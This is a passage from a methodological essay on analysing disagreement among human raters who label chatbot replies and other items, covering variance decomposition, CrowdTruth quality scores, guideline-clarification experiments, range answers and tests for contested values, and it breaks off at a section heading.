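Differences between rules can account for much of the variance in labels but none of the variance in disagreement, or the reverse. Suppose raters say that 90% of replies meet one rule and 10% meet another, and pairs of raters disagree equally often under both. The difference between the rules then accounts for 64% of the variance in the labels and none of the variance in disagreement. If raters instead answer "yes" half the time under both rules, but are unanimous on every reply under the first and evenly split on every reply under the second, the difference accounts for none of the variance in the labels and all of the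 variance in disagreement. Only in the second case would an analyst have reason to look for a fault in one of the rules.

### Physicians rating medical replies

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, ran both analyses on 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement recorded whether a chatbot's reply to a medical prompt met one criterion. The judgements covered 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is a combination of prompt, reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

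| Part | Share of variance in the labels |
|---|---|
| Criterion (the rule) | 15.8% |
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The small physician share means few physicians were, on average, much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Borgohain and Mariathas found seven outliers, but removing their votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes more than disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas's model has terms only for the physician and the criterion, so the remainder also includes differences between replies that the physicians agreed on. For example, if they all agree that one reply meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference goes into the remainder. Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless equate the remainder with pattern noise and occasion noise, the lasting and passing differences in how people respond to particular cases.

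A rough calculation from the paper's averages separates disagreement between physicians from differences between cases. Pairs of physicians gave different labels on about 22% of cases. With yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement on the same case, including chance, therefore makes up about 61% of the variance, much less than 82%. The other 39% comes from differences that physicians agreed on, with 15.8 points from differences between criteria and about 23 from differences between cases.

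In the second analysis, the criterion explained 3.6 to 3.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the measure, or 6.9% in a model designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the criterion explains very little of the disagreement among physicians.

The 3.9% share of variance understates how much the criteria matter. Whether two physicians disagree on a case is a yes-or-no event, and most of its variance would remain even if somebody knew its exact probability. A 3.9% share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between criteria. One criterion might divide physicians on 14% of cases and another on 31%, which would help a developer decide which to rewrite first.

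The paper also looked for features that predict disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria with more value-laden wording, but wording and length together explained about 1% of the variation. A model using simple features such as length ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on numerical summaries of the full text were no better than guessing.

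Physicians' disagreement didn't differ significantly when they judged cases in their own specialty (p = 0.40), but the test was weak. The dataset doesn't give physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred each one from the type of case that the physician had graded most often. On average, that type made up only 42% of a physician's cases, and a language model had sorted the prompts into specialties. A cardiologist who had mostly graded family-medicine prompts would count as a family doctor. Errors like this would hide a real effect, and Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that one could exist.

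Two features of the data limit every result. Exactly two graders judged 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every disagreement is one against one, and nobody graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians' inconsistency with themselves could account for 20 to 40% of the remainder. That range is a guess, because it is based on the pathologists who reproduced only 53% of their own diagnoses of atypia, an unusually difficult diagnosis.

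### What the tags for medical uncertainty measure

Physicians also agreed on tags for the uncertainty in each HealthBench prompt, in a process separate from the grading. Uncertainty is reducible if the prompt lacks context or is ambiguously worded, and irreducible if medicine has no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared these tags with disagreement across 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
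|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of disagreement are 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, for prompts with reducible uncertainty and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, for prompts with none. The odds are therefore about two and a half times as high for prompts with reducible uncertainty.

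Borgohain and Mariathas take the result as evidence that missing information divides physicians more than genuine medical ambiguity does. However, the odds ratio of 1.01 for irreducible uncertainty doesn't show that physicians agree about unsettled medicine, because the tag describes the medicine, while the label records whether a reply met a criterion. If a patient asks which of two treatments is better and trials haven't settled the matter, a criterion might require the reply to explain that the evidence is uncertain. Two physicians can easily agree that it does, even if they would prescribe different treatments. A criterion requiring the reply to recommend the better treatment would probably divide them.

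Missing context and vague rules are also hard to separate in the result for reducible uncertainty. If a parent asks for a dose without giving the child's age, physicians may disagree because they imagine children of different ages. They may also disagree because the criterion requires the reply to ask for "necessary" information, and they have different ideas about what is necessary. In HealthBench, disagreement was highest (30.0%) in the part about seeking context and lowest (19.2%) in the part about expressing uncertainty. The comparison of tags doesn't adjust for the criterion, so some of the gap between them may come from the rules physicians applied to each type of prompt.

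A separate set of tags shows the same pattern. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases whose prompts lacked enough context and on 25.8% of cases whose prompts had enough. These comparisons are still between different prompts, so to test the explanation directly, researchers would have to add the child's age to a random half of the prompts and see whether disagreement fell.

### The CrowdTruth quality scores

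A variance decomposition describes a whole collection, but an analyst also needs to know which items and raters to look at. CrowdTruth gives every item, rater and category a quality score between 0 and 1. In the 2.0 version by Dumitrache and colleagues, the calculation has six steps:

1. Write each answer as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each category the rater chose. If the categories are safe and unsafe, "safe" is (1, 0) and "unsafe" is (0, 1).
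2. Measure how similar two answers are by their cosine, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with nothing in common.
3. Score each item by the average similarity between all pairs of raters who judged it.
4. Score each rater by multiplying two averages, the rater's similarity to every other rater individually and the rater's similarity to the others' combined answers.
5. Score each category by how likely a second rater is to choose it for an item when a first rater has done so.
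6. Start with every score at 1, then repeat steps 2 to 5, using the latest scores as weights, until the numbers settle.

With q_i for the score of rater i and s_ij for the similarity of two raters' answers, the score of an item is

Σ s_ij q_i q_j / Σ q_i q_j

where the sums run over all pairs of raters. Through these weights, the scores allow for the way unclear items and careless raters affect each other. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of an item on which raters split evenly, where the item's score falls a lot and the raters' scores fall less.

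Suppose five raters label three replies as safe or unsafe. All five label a cake recipe safe and a threat against the user unsafe. Three label a reply about assisted dying safe, and two label it unsafe.

On the first pass, the recipe and the threat both score 1. Four of the ten pairs of raters agree on the assisted dying reply, so it scores 0.40, which is 1 minus the pairwise disagreement.

Each approver is compared with four other raters on three replies and agrees in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so the first average is 0.83. The second average uses the cosine between the approver's answer and the others' combined answers on each reply. The cosine is 1 on the first two replies, where they match perfectly. On the third, the others gave two "safe" and two "unsafe" answers, so it is 2/√(2² + 2²) = 0.71. The three values average 0.90, and the rater score is 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.75.

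An objector agrees with the other raters in 9 of 12 comparisons, so the first average is 0.75. On the third reply, the others gave three "safe" answers and one "unsafe", so the cosine is 1/√(3² + 1²) = 0.32 and the second average is 0.77. The rater score is 0.75 × 0.77 = 0.58. Both categories score 0.85.

| Score | First pass | After the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe and threat | 1 | 1 |
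| Assisted-dying reply | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Each approver | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Each objector | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Each category | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The objectors' score rises after the first pass because the disputed reply now counts for less than half as much as the other two. Their final score is still below the approvers', though nothing suggests they worked less carefully.

The last score measures how clearly an item fits a category. It is the share of raters who chose that category, weighted by rater quality. Three of five raters called the assisted-dying reply safe, which gives an unweighted share of 0.60 and a weighted share of 0.63.

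This score is most useful when raters can give several answers. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) describes a sound that ten people labelled with keywords. Five wrote "animal", three "dog barking" and two "walking". Majority voting kept only "animal", while an earlier version of the CrowdTruth score preserved the more specific descriptions by giving "animal" 0.79, "dog barking" 0.47 and "walking" 0.31.

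### When a minority agrees with itself

The main objection to these scores is that they penalise raters who disagree with the majority for a consistent reason. In the worked example the penalty is modest because two of the three replies are uncontroversial. If every reply in the project divided the same raters three to two, the first pass would give each approver a score of 0.35 and each objector 0.08. Under the published formulas, further passes would push the objectors' scores towards 0. As the objectors lost weight, the scores of the disputed replies would rise from 0.40 towards 1, so the method would rate contested replies as perfectly clear.

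Dumitrache and colleagues give two replies in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*. They write that the purpose is "not to penalize disagreement with the majority" but to find outliers who disagree constantly, and they check a sample of the results by hand. But someone with a firm moral view will also disagree constantly if the items keep raising the same moral question, so protecting that person from being penalized depends mostly on the hand check.

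The other reply is that similarity between individual raters can reveal what the CrowdTruth 2.0 paper calls "communities of thought". This is true of the pairwise similarities. In the worked example, the two objectors agree with each other on every reply, which is a good reason to suspect a shared view, but the rater score averages that pattern away. An analyst looking for communities should therefore examine the full table of agreement between pairs before weighting or removing anyone.

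Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested the objection on real ratings. They used DICES, whose original quality checks had flagged 19 of 123 raters as spammers, and a survey of 207 crowd workers that included 40 known spammers. They removed the raters who scored lowest by CrowdTruth, average kappa and MACE (a statistical model that estimates each rater's competence), and compared the results with those of removing raters at random.

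CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers the most. On DICES, it also moved the average labels away from the genuine raters' averages faster than the other methods did. It soon became worse there at identifying spammers than a rule that removed nobody. All the methods distorted the averages once they removed more than about 5% of raters.

This is partly because the methods are based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers looked much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A rater who clicks "safe" every time will often agree with the majority if most replies are safe, while a thoughtful objector may not. Only two datasets had the records needed for this test, and both contained opinions. The scores may work better on questions with less room for legitimate disagreement.

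### Strictness and ranking

Two raters can disagree because one is stricter, or because they have different ideas about which replies are worse. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes with a two-stage model, in which a rater first perceives how severe a violation is, then turns that perception into a score. Raters who perceive the same order of severity may still use the scale differently. One may grade three replies 0, 1 and 2, while another grades them 2, 3 and 4. If a third rater grades them 2, 1 and 0, shifting the scale can't make those scores match the others, because the order is reversed.

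Mishra and colleagues measure whether a rater's higher scores go with more severe violations, and how well those scores separate violations from acceptable replies. Both measures need a reference for severity, which can come from trained raters following a guideline or from the rest of the crowd. If the crowd is the reference, a minority who rank severity consistently but differently from the majority will score badly, so a low score means that a rater disagrees with the crowd, not necessarily that the rater's judgement is poor.

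Yes-or-no labels make differences in strictness harder to see. Suppose two raters would rank ten replies identically from worst to best, but the strict one flags the worst seven and the lenient one flags the worst three. They disagree about the middle four only because one is stricter, yet a simple additive decomposition of their labels assigns 60% of the variation to items, 16% to raters and 24% to the remainder. The additive model assumes that the strict rater is stricter about every reply, but the two raters' labels are identical for the six replies that both flag or both pass. For the same reason, the 2.4% physician share in HealthBench may understate how much strictness contributed to disagreement.

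Ratings from *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) show both kinds of difference. Three raters judged whether news and Reddit texts expressed stigma about mental illness. In one round of 150 texts, a new rater found stigma in 100, while the two returning raters found it in 45 and 37. The new rater agreed with the returning raters on only 54% and 55% of the texts, while the returning raters agreed with each other on 69%.

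Most of the new rater's disagreement with the others, however, is what a lower threshold would produce. If a lower threshold explained all of it, the new rater's 100 texts would include every text that the others had marked. The published agreement figures imply that the 100 texts included between 84% and 95% of each returning rater's choices, compared with about 67% if the new rater had chosen at random.

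The two returning raters had similar thresholds but often chose different texts. One found stigma in 45 texts and the other in 37, with only 18 in common. They disagreed about 46 texts, and the difference in their totals accounts for 8 of those. For the other 38, each rater found stigma in 19 texts that the other had passed, and no change of threshold could remove that disagreement.

A few borderline examples might be enough to bring the new rater's threshold into line, whereas the returning raters would have to work out why they were choosing different texts. Someone who looked only at the agreement figures would see the new rater as the problem. Nobody judged the texts twice, so some of the returning raters' choices may also have been slips. Baes and colleagues also introduced a more explicit rule for identifying stigma in that round, and the new rater's threshold may differ because that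 rater understood the rule differently from the others.

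## Testing for vagueness by clarifying the guideline

The stigma study introduced a clearer rule and a new rater in the same round, so nobody can tell which changed the labels. To test whether a rule is vague, an analyst needs to change only the rule. If disagreement then falls, the old rule probably left a gap that raters filled in different ways.

Suppose ten raters have judged several hundred replies under a guideline that forbids "offensive language", and 45 of the replies split them badly. The experiment has five steps:

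1. Group the disputed items by the question that seems to divide the raters. Perhaps 20 of the 45 replies quote a slur in order to explain it, 15 mock a public figure, and the other ten have nothing obvious in common.
2. Write a sentence that would decide one group, such as "Quoting an offensive word to explain it is not a violation". Record the label it implies for each item.
3. Recruit raters who haven't seen the items, and assign each one at random to the old guideline or the new one.
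4. Have both groups rate the same items, and compare their disagreement.
5. Have both groups rate some other replies that quote slurs, which the author of the sentence had not seen when writing it.

Recording the implied labels in advance also tests whether the sentence is clear. If the person who wrote it can't tell which label a reply should get under it, raters won't be able to either.

The table shows invented results, with ten fresh raters under each guideline. The figures are pairwise disagreement.

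| Replies | First panel, old guideline | Fresh raters, old guideline | Fresh raters, new guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 disputed replies that quote a slur | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 20 unseen replies that quote a slur | not rated | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 20 replies on other subjects | not rated | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Disagreement was 0.32 lower among raters given the new guideline than in the first panel, but 0.08 of that difference arose without any change to the rule. The sentence added to the guideline accounts for the remaining 0.24. On unseen replies it accounts for a reduction of 0.16, which is a better guide to its effect in the rest of the project. Disagreement on other subjects hardly differs between the two fresh groups, so the raters with the new guideline weren't simply more careful.

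Each rater judges every item, so one careless person can affect all 20 comparisons. A permutation test allows for this. The analyst randomly splits the 20 fresh raters into two groups of ten, recalculates the difference in disagreement, and repeats this a few thousand times. If only 1% of the splits give a fall as large as the real one, chance differences between the raters are unlikely to explain it.

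### Improvements that the new rule did not cause

Some of the improvement, possibly a large part, comes from picking items that split the first panel by chance. Suppose a project has 200 replies, and 20% of all possible raters would dissent on each of them. Two raters then disagree on any reply with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. With ten raters per reply, about 24 of the 200 will get four or more dissenters by chance, and disagreement on those 24 will average 0.54. If the analyst selects those replies, rewrites the rule and has new raters judge them, disagreement will fall by 40%, back to about 0.32, even if the rewriting had no effect.

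Disagreement also falls when a new rule makes nearly every answer the same. Suppose raters ignore the replies and answer "yes" at random half the time, so that pairs disagree 50% of the time. If a new wording, such as "could anybody find this offensive?", leads them to answer "yes" 95% of the time, still at random, pairs disagree 9.5% of the time. Alpha is about 0 in both cases because the answers have nothing to do with the replies.

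The sentence about quoting slurs carries this risk because it makes most of the disputed replies acceptable. The analyst should therefore add some replies that quote a slur to insult the user, which are still violations. These will show which raters have understood the sentence and which have learned only that quoting a slur is fine, because the second group will pass them.

Raters can also learn what the author wants without the written guideline becoming any clearer. If the author answers their questions and corrects their practice labels, they will get better at predicting the author's verdicts and agree more often, but a new team with only the text might disagree as much as before. Raters in the experiment should therefore receive the guideline in writing, with no coaching.

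The test can also miss a real gap in the rule. Some raters won't read the new sentence, and others will misunderstand it, so the form should ask them to apply it to one or two simple cases. The new sentence may also be vague, and raters who disagreed about "offensive" may then disagree about what counts as explaining a word.

### Clarifying a rule with examples

People who write a guideline often can't see its gaps, because the intended reading feels like the only one. Pradhan and colleagues therefore had crowd workers look for gaps before the rating began, by searching the web for pictures where the answer to "Is there a dog in this image?" was unclear. One worker sent a picture of a Chihuahua labelled "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term covers small breeds as well as children's toys. Another sent a photograph of a television bounty hunter known as Dog, which the researchers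 at first mistook for spam.

In the next stage, the person who wants the labels decides some of the unclear cases, and these decisions go into the instructions as examples. Other workers then label the images. Pradhan and colleagues tried this on 40 images with three questions, each of which could be meant in two ways. For example, someone asking about dogs might want only dogs, or wolves and foxes too because the labels will train a system to avoid animals. Nine workers labelled each image under each version of the instructions.

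The table gives the share of labels that matched the intention. The last two columns come from the task in which wolves and foxes counted as dogs but toys did not.

| Examples in the instructions | Average of six tasks | Wolves and foxes | Stuffed toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 22% |
| Chosen at random | 78% | 15% | 22% |
| Pictures of unclear cases | 86% | 44% | 100% |
| Names of unclear cases | 89% | 74% | 100% |
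| Both pictures and names | 89% | 48% | 89% |

Workers who learned that a robot dog didn't count worked out that a stuffed dog didn't either, even though the task's instructions never mentioned stuffed toys. So they had learned a general rule from the examples. The unseen items in the experiment are meant to detect this kind of generalization.

These figures measure accuracy, which can rise while agreement falls. With random examples, 85% of the labels for wolves and foxes were the same wrong answer. If that rate was similar for each picture, pairs of workers disagreed about 25% of the time. With the names of unclear cases, 74% of the labels were right, and on the same assumption pairs disagreed about 38% of the time. Someone who looked only at disagreement would conclude that the names had made the instructions worse, even though they had corrected a common misreading. To catch this, the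 analyst needs the labels recorded in advance.

The study is small, and the researchers chose both the intentions and the examples. But it shows that a majority vote can't fix a vague question. In two of the six tasks, with random examples, the majority of nine workers gave the unintended answer on the unclear cases.

### Range answers

A rater who gives a reply 5 out of 10 may be sure it deserves a 5, or may think anything from 2 to 8 would be reasonable. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separated these two cases by having raters mark a range of acceptable grades on a scale, then calculated two scores for each item.

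If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and rater i gives a range from l_i to u_i, the ambiguity score is the average width of the n raters' ranges:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σ (u_i − l_i)

The disagreement score depends on how much the ranges overlap. Let o_ij be the share of rater i's range that rater j's range covers. Wide ranges overlap a good deal by chance, so Chen and Zhang subtract the width of rater j's range, which is roughly the overlap they would expect if it lay at random on the scale:

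disagreement = −(1/n) Σ [o_ij − (u_j − l_j)]

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different raters. Suppose one rater answers 0.2 to 0.4 and another 0.6 to 0.8. Both ranges are 0.2 wide, so ambiguity is 0.2. They don't overlap, so each rater contributes 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The average is −0.2, and reversing the sign gives a disagreement of 0.2.

If both raters answer 0.2 to 0.8, ambiguity is 0.6. Each range covers the whole of the other, so each rater contributes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and disagreement is −0.4. A negative score means the ranges overlap more than they would by chance.

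| Ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2–0.8 and 0.2–0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.2–0.4 and 0.2–0.8 | 0.4 | −0.27 |

If each rater had given only the midpoint of their range, both raters in the second row would have answered 0.5 and looked certain. The formula adds the contributions from all the other raters, so the disagreement score tends to move further from zero as a panel grows. Analysts should compare scores only between items with the same number of raters.

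Chen and Zhang used these scores to decide how to treat each item, adding context when ambiguity was high and new guidelines when disagreement was high. To test this, they had crowd workers rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments for toxicity. Separate groups rated the items unchanged, with context, or with new guidelines, with five raters per item in each condition. The context was an example sentence for each word in a pair, or the preceding comment for a Wikipedia comment. Other workers produced the guidelines by discussing the items in groups of two or three and proposing a rule for similar cases.

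| What changed | Items | Measure | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 10% with most disagreement | Disagreement | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Context | 10% with most ambiguity | Ambiguity | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Context | All | Disagreement | +2.06% | +3.54% |

Neither of the small increases in the last row reached the researchers' threshold for significance. Over all the items, both average scores rose slightly, but the new guidelines had no significant effect on either. Some of the guidelines, such as one stating that antonyms are similar, were too narrow to help with other items. Others introduced new vague words, such as "condescending" in a guideline stating that condescending statements are likely to be toxic.

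Context sometimes made raters less certain for a good reason. For example, "bank" and "money" seem closely related until the example sentence is about somebody sitting on a river bank.

The top 10% is only five items per task, and Chen and Zhang chose them because they had the highest disagreement under the original conditions. Disagreement was therefore likely to fall somewhat even without new guidelines, and no second group rated the same items unchanged to measure that fall. Fresh raters also judged the five most disputed items with added context, which provides an indirect check. If the expected fall explained the whole improvement, disagreement should have fallen in that group too, but only the new guidelines produced a significant fall. The expected fall is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement. But the added context may have raised disagreement and hidden some of that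 fall, so the 22.2% and 11.2% probably overstate the guidelines' effect.

The same problem affects a simulation in which Chen and Zhang replaced the ratings of the highest-scoring items with ratings from the context or guideline groups. Both average scores fell in both tasks, but not significantly. Replacing extreme scores with new ones would tend to lower the average even if the context and guideline changes had no effect.

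The disagreement score is also limited for diagnosis because it mixes vagueness with contestedness. Raters who confidently read "offensive" in different ways will give narrow ranges far apart, and so will raters who differ about assisted dying. Chen and Zhang say that disagreement may come from different perspectives or an underspecified task. A rater who notices both readings of "offensive" may give a wide range instead, so vagueness can also raise the ambiguity score. That score also rises when a rater lacks context or can't check a claim, so it mixes causes, as does HealthBench's tag for reducible uncertainty, which covers both missing context and unclear wording. Range answers help an analyst choose which items to test, but they don't replace the comparison between guidelines.

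### A gap in the Thai bar regulation

An analyst can sometimes find a gap in a guideline by comparing it with the ratings. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners marked 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination, five on each of three questions. All three used the same model answers and the official marking regulation. Their marks agreed fairly well on two of the questions, with an alpha of 0.75. On the third, alpha was −0.34, and three essays accounted for most of the disagreement.

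| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disputed essay | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second disputed essay | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Third disputed essay | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average of the other 12 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

In each disputed essay, the candidate reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the Civil and Commercial Code that was decisive in the model answer. Under the regulation, a right conclusion earns 0 to 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good. The regulation does not specify which description fits an essay that leaves out the decisive section. Examiner A apparently thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, while B and C thought the reasoning still worked.

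General strictness doesn't explain the split, because A's marks were more than five points below the other raters' on these three essays but less than a point below on the remaining 12. Carelessness is also unlikely, because A made nearly the same choice three times.

Vagueness is a reasonable diagnosis, but nobody gave the examiners an amended regulation to see whether they would converge. The evidence also comes from only three essays on one question. Examiner A may also firmly believe that a lawyer who misses the decisive provision hasn't reasoned properly. The examiners would then be disagreeing partly about professional standards, and the gap in the regulation would be allowing them to apply their own.

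### Why a clean split can mean an unclear rule

The examiners' marks on these essays fell into two clusters, as we would expect if the regulation had two plausible readings. A vague rule won't necessarily scatter raters across every possible label.

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected five labels for each of 1,500 items in seven tasks, including sorting images and extracting medical terms. All five raters chose different labels on only about 1% of the items, and Ke and colleagues infer that most items retain partial consensus. This is a fair description, but someone might go further and argue that unclear guidelines would make total divergence common.

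That argument fails even for a very vague rule. Suppose a rule has two readings, each leading to a different label, and each of five raters is equally likely to adopt either. They will split 3 to 2 on 62.5% of items and 4 to 1 on 31.25%, and agree on the rest. They will never produce five different labels, even if they have 31 to choose from, because that would take five different readings.

Total divergence was impossible in three of the seven tasks because raters had only two or three labels. The task about the privacy of medical information, which had two labels, had the lowest agreement of the seven, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.39. If the two labels were about equally common, roughly 31% of pairs of ratings disagreed.

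Ke and colleagues have a better reason to think their guidelines were clear. All ten raters first labelled about 50 items per task, and the researchers answered their questions and revised the rules. They conclude that the remaining disagreement reflects genuine difficulty and not inconsistent readings of the rules. The revision probably helped, but everyone in the main round used the revised guideline, so we can't compare the two versions to see how much vagueness it removed. A new team that had only the text, without the answers to the raters' questions, might also agree less. For any pair of labels that raters often confuse, the guideline experiment could show whether the cause is vague rules or genuine difficulty.

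### Rules that impose agreement

A fall in disagreement shows that the new rule changed the labels, but not that the raters' views were the same all along. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish descriptive rating, which encourages raters to give their own judgement, from prescriptive rating, which has them apply somebody else's standard. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and all the groups judged the same 200 tweets.

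| Group | What raters judged | Guidance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether they personally found the tweet hateful | None beyond the question | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Whether it met the criteria for hate speech | Detailed guidelines | 0.78 |
| Control | Whether it met the criteria for hate speech | A short definition | 0.15 |

The control group and the prescriptive group answered the same question, so the detailed guidelines are the likely reason agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.78. The short definition had left raters to decide for themselves which tweets it covered, and the detailed guidelines largely settled that. But the descriptive group's 0.20 suggests that people's own opinions about the tweets remained far apart, so the higher agreement shows that raters applied the standard in the same way, not that they thought it was right.

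Each rater belonged to only one group, so the study can't show how many people in the prescriptive group privately disagreed with the labels they gave. A project team can find out by asking every rater both which label the rule requires and which label they think is right.

| Answers about the rule | Raters' own views | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Neither vagueness nor contestedness shows up |
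| Agree | Split | The rule settles a matter on which raters differ |
| Split | Agree | The rule is vague, though raters want the same result |
| Split | Split | The rule is vague and raters' views may be filling the gap |

Suppose ten raters all say that a new rule permits the chatbot's reply on assisted dying, but six of them think the chatbot shouldn't have given it. If the project recorded only whether the rule permits the reply, anyone who later trained a model on those labels couldn't tell that most of the raters objected.

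When raters split on both questions, the analyst should check whether the same people dissent each time. Suppose that under the old rule, five of the six objectors say it forbids the reply, and none of the other four raters do. The objectors are probably filling a gap in the rule with their own values. A clearer rule will make the labels agree, but the project still has to decide whose view the rule should follow.

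Answering one question can influence the answer to the other, so half the raters should answer the question about the rule first, and the other half should start with the question about their own view. Alternatively, the project can ask the two questions in separate sessions. A split in raters' own views doesn't prove that their values differ, because they may mean different things by "hateful".

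Another check is to write one rule that permits the reply and one that forbids it, and give each to a random half of the raters. If the labels follow the rule in both groups, they show what the rule requires and very little about what the raters believe.

### Why borderline cases remain

Some items remain borderline even under a well-written rule. In *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students graded plain-language summaries of clinical trials from 1 to 4 for how accurately they described the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. Agreement on the first 30 summaries was low, so the researchers made the instructions clearer and more detailed. The students then regraded those 30 and graded another 30. Agreement improved overall, but the students still disagreed substantially about patients and outcomes, and the researchers turned to discussion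 to reduce the remaining disagreement.

Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the same two people graded throughout and there was no comparison group. The paper also gives no agreement figures from before the change. The persistent disagreement makes sense given the scale, on which a "somewhat" inaccurate description earned a 3 and one with "severe" inaccuracies earned a 2. More instructions can explain the difference between those words, but mistakes in a summary vary gradually in seriousness, so some will fall near the boundary wherever the guideline puts it.

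A simple model shows what clarification can achieve. Suppose raters judge how offensive replies are on a scale from 0 to 10, and mark a reply as a violation if they place it above 5. Their impressions of a reply vary around its true position with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each rater has an even chance of marking a reply at exactly 5 as a violation, so half of all pairs of raters disagree about it. Raters split 80 to 20 or more evenly on replies between about 4.2 and 5.8, which make up 17% of all replies if replies are spread evenly along the scale.

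Suppose a clearer guideline halves the variation. The band shrinks to between 4.6 and 5.4, and only 8% of replies fall in it. That is a large improvement, but raters still split evenly on the reply at 5. If the line moved to 6, they would agree on that reply but split on a different one.

An analyst should therefore judge a new rule by how many items still divide raters, not by whether any do. Some items will always be the worst, so an analyst who looks only at those after each revision may keep adding rules. Chen and Zhang warn that a guideline can become so long that raters struggle to find or understand the relevant part. They suggest raters might work from past decisions instead, as courts do with precedents.

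Rules that replace judgement with a mechanical check leave fewer borderline cases. If a guideline defined a violation as any reply that contains a word from a fixed list, raters would hardly ever disagree. But it would forbid a reply explaining the history of a slur and allow abuse in polite language. Aroyo and Welty criticised a guideline with a similar fault, which classed a woman as being in the city she had escaped.

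Range answers can help an analyst decide whether to revise a rule again. If raters give ranges that cross the line between acceptable and unacceptable, they probably see the reply as borderline, and adding another sentence to the rule may only shift the difficulty to other replies. If they give narrow ranges on opposite sides of the line, they may still be reading the rule differently, or they may read it the same way and disagree about the reply.

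## Testing for contestedness by comparing groups and values

Raters who read a rule the same way may still disagree about whether a reply breaks it. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of such disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), and his examples include art and democracy. People who understand one another well still argue about which governments are democratic because they give different weight to elections, equality and participation, and each side can give reasons for its view.

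Gallie's idea explains why some disputes survive full understanding, but it can't identify them in a set of ratings. Raters who argue about "offensive" may have different values, or they may not have noticed that they mean different things. To test for contestedness, an analyst looks for a division among the raters that existed before they saw the items, then checks whether it persists once the question is clear. The test has five steps:

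1. Before looking at the ratings, list the groups or values that might divide raters on each rule.
2. Compare disagreement between raters in the same group with disagreement between raters from different groups.
3. Shuffle the group labels among the raters many times, to see how often chance produces as large a difference.
4. Correct for the number of comparisons.
5. Repeat the comparison with fresh raters, half of whom get a clarified guideline.

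The clarification in step 5 should explain the question but leave the answer open, because a rule that dictates the answer would force raters to agree. For the quoted slur, it might define offensive language as language that demeans a person or group. For assisted dying, it might specify that raters should judge whether a chatbot ought to give this help where the law allows it. The table shows invented results for 50 raters from each group under each guideline.

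| Reply | Mark a violation, original guideline | Mark a violation, clarified guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted slur | 70% of older raters, 40% of younger | 22% of older raters, 20% of younger |
| Assisted dying | 76% of religious raters, 24% of others | 74% of religious raters, 28% of others |

The gap between older and younger raters falls from 30 points to 2, so the two groups had probably read "offensive" differently. The gap over assisted dying falls only from 52 points to 46. With this many raters, the standard error of each change is about 12 points, so the 6-point fall could easily be due to chance. An analyst using only the original guideline would have found a large gap for both replies and might have called both contested.

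### Why a large gap adds little disagreement

Suppose 60% of one group object to a reply and 40% of another group do. Two raters from the same group disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and two raters from different groups disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A gap of 20 percentage points has raised disagreement by only 4. In general, if p_A and p_B are the shares who object,

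disagreement across groups − average disagreement within groups = (p_A − p_B)²

The formula squares the gap between the groups' averages, so a 10-point gap adds 1 point of disagreement and a 50-point gap adds 25. Studies that compare pairs of raters therefore tend to find small differences even where the groups' averages clearly differ. It is best to report both the gap between averages and the disagreement between pairs.

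### Shuffling the group labels

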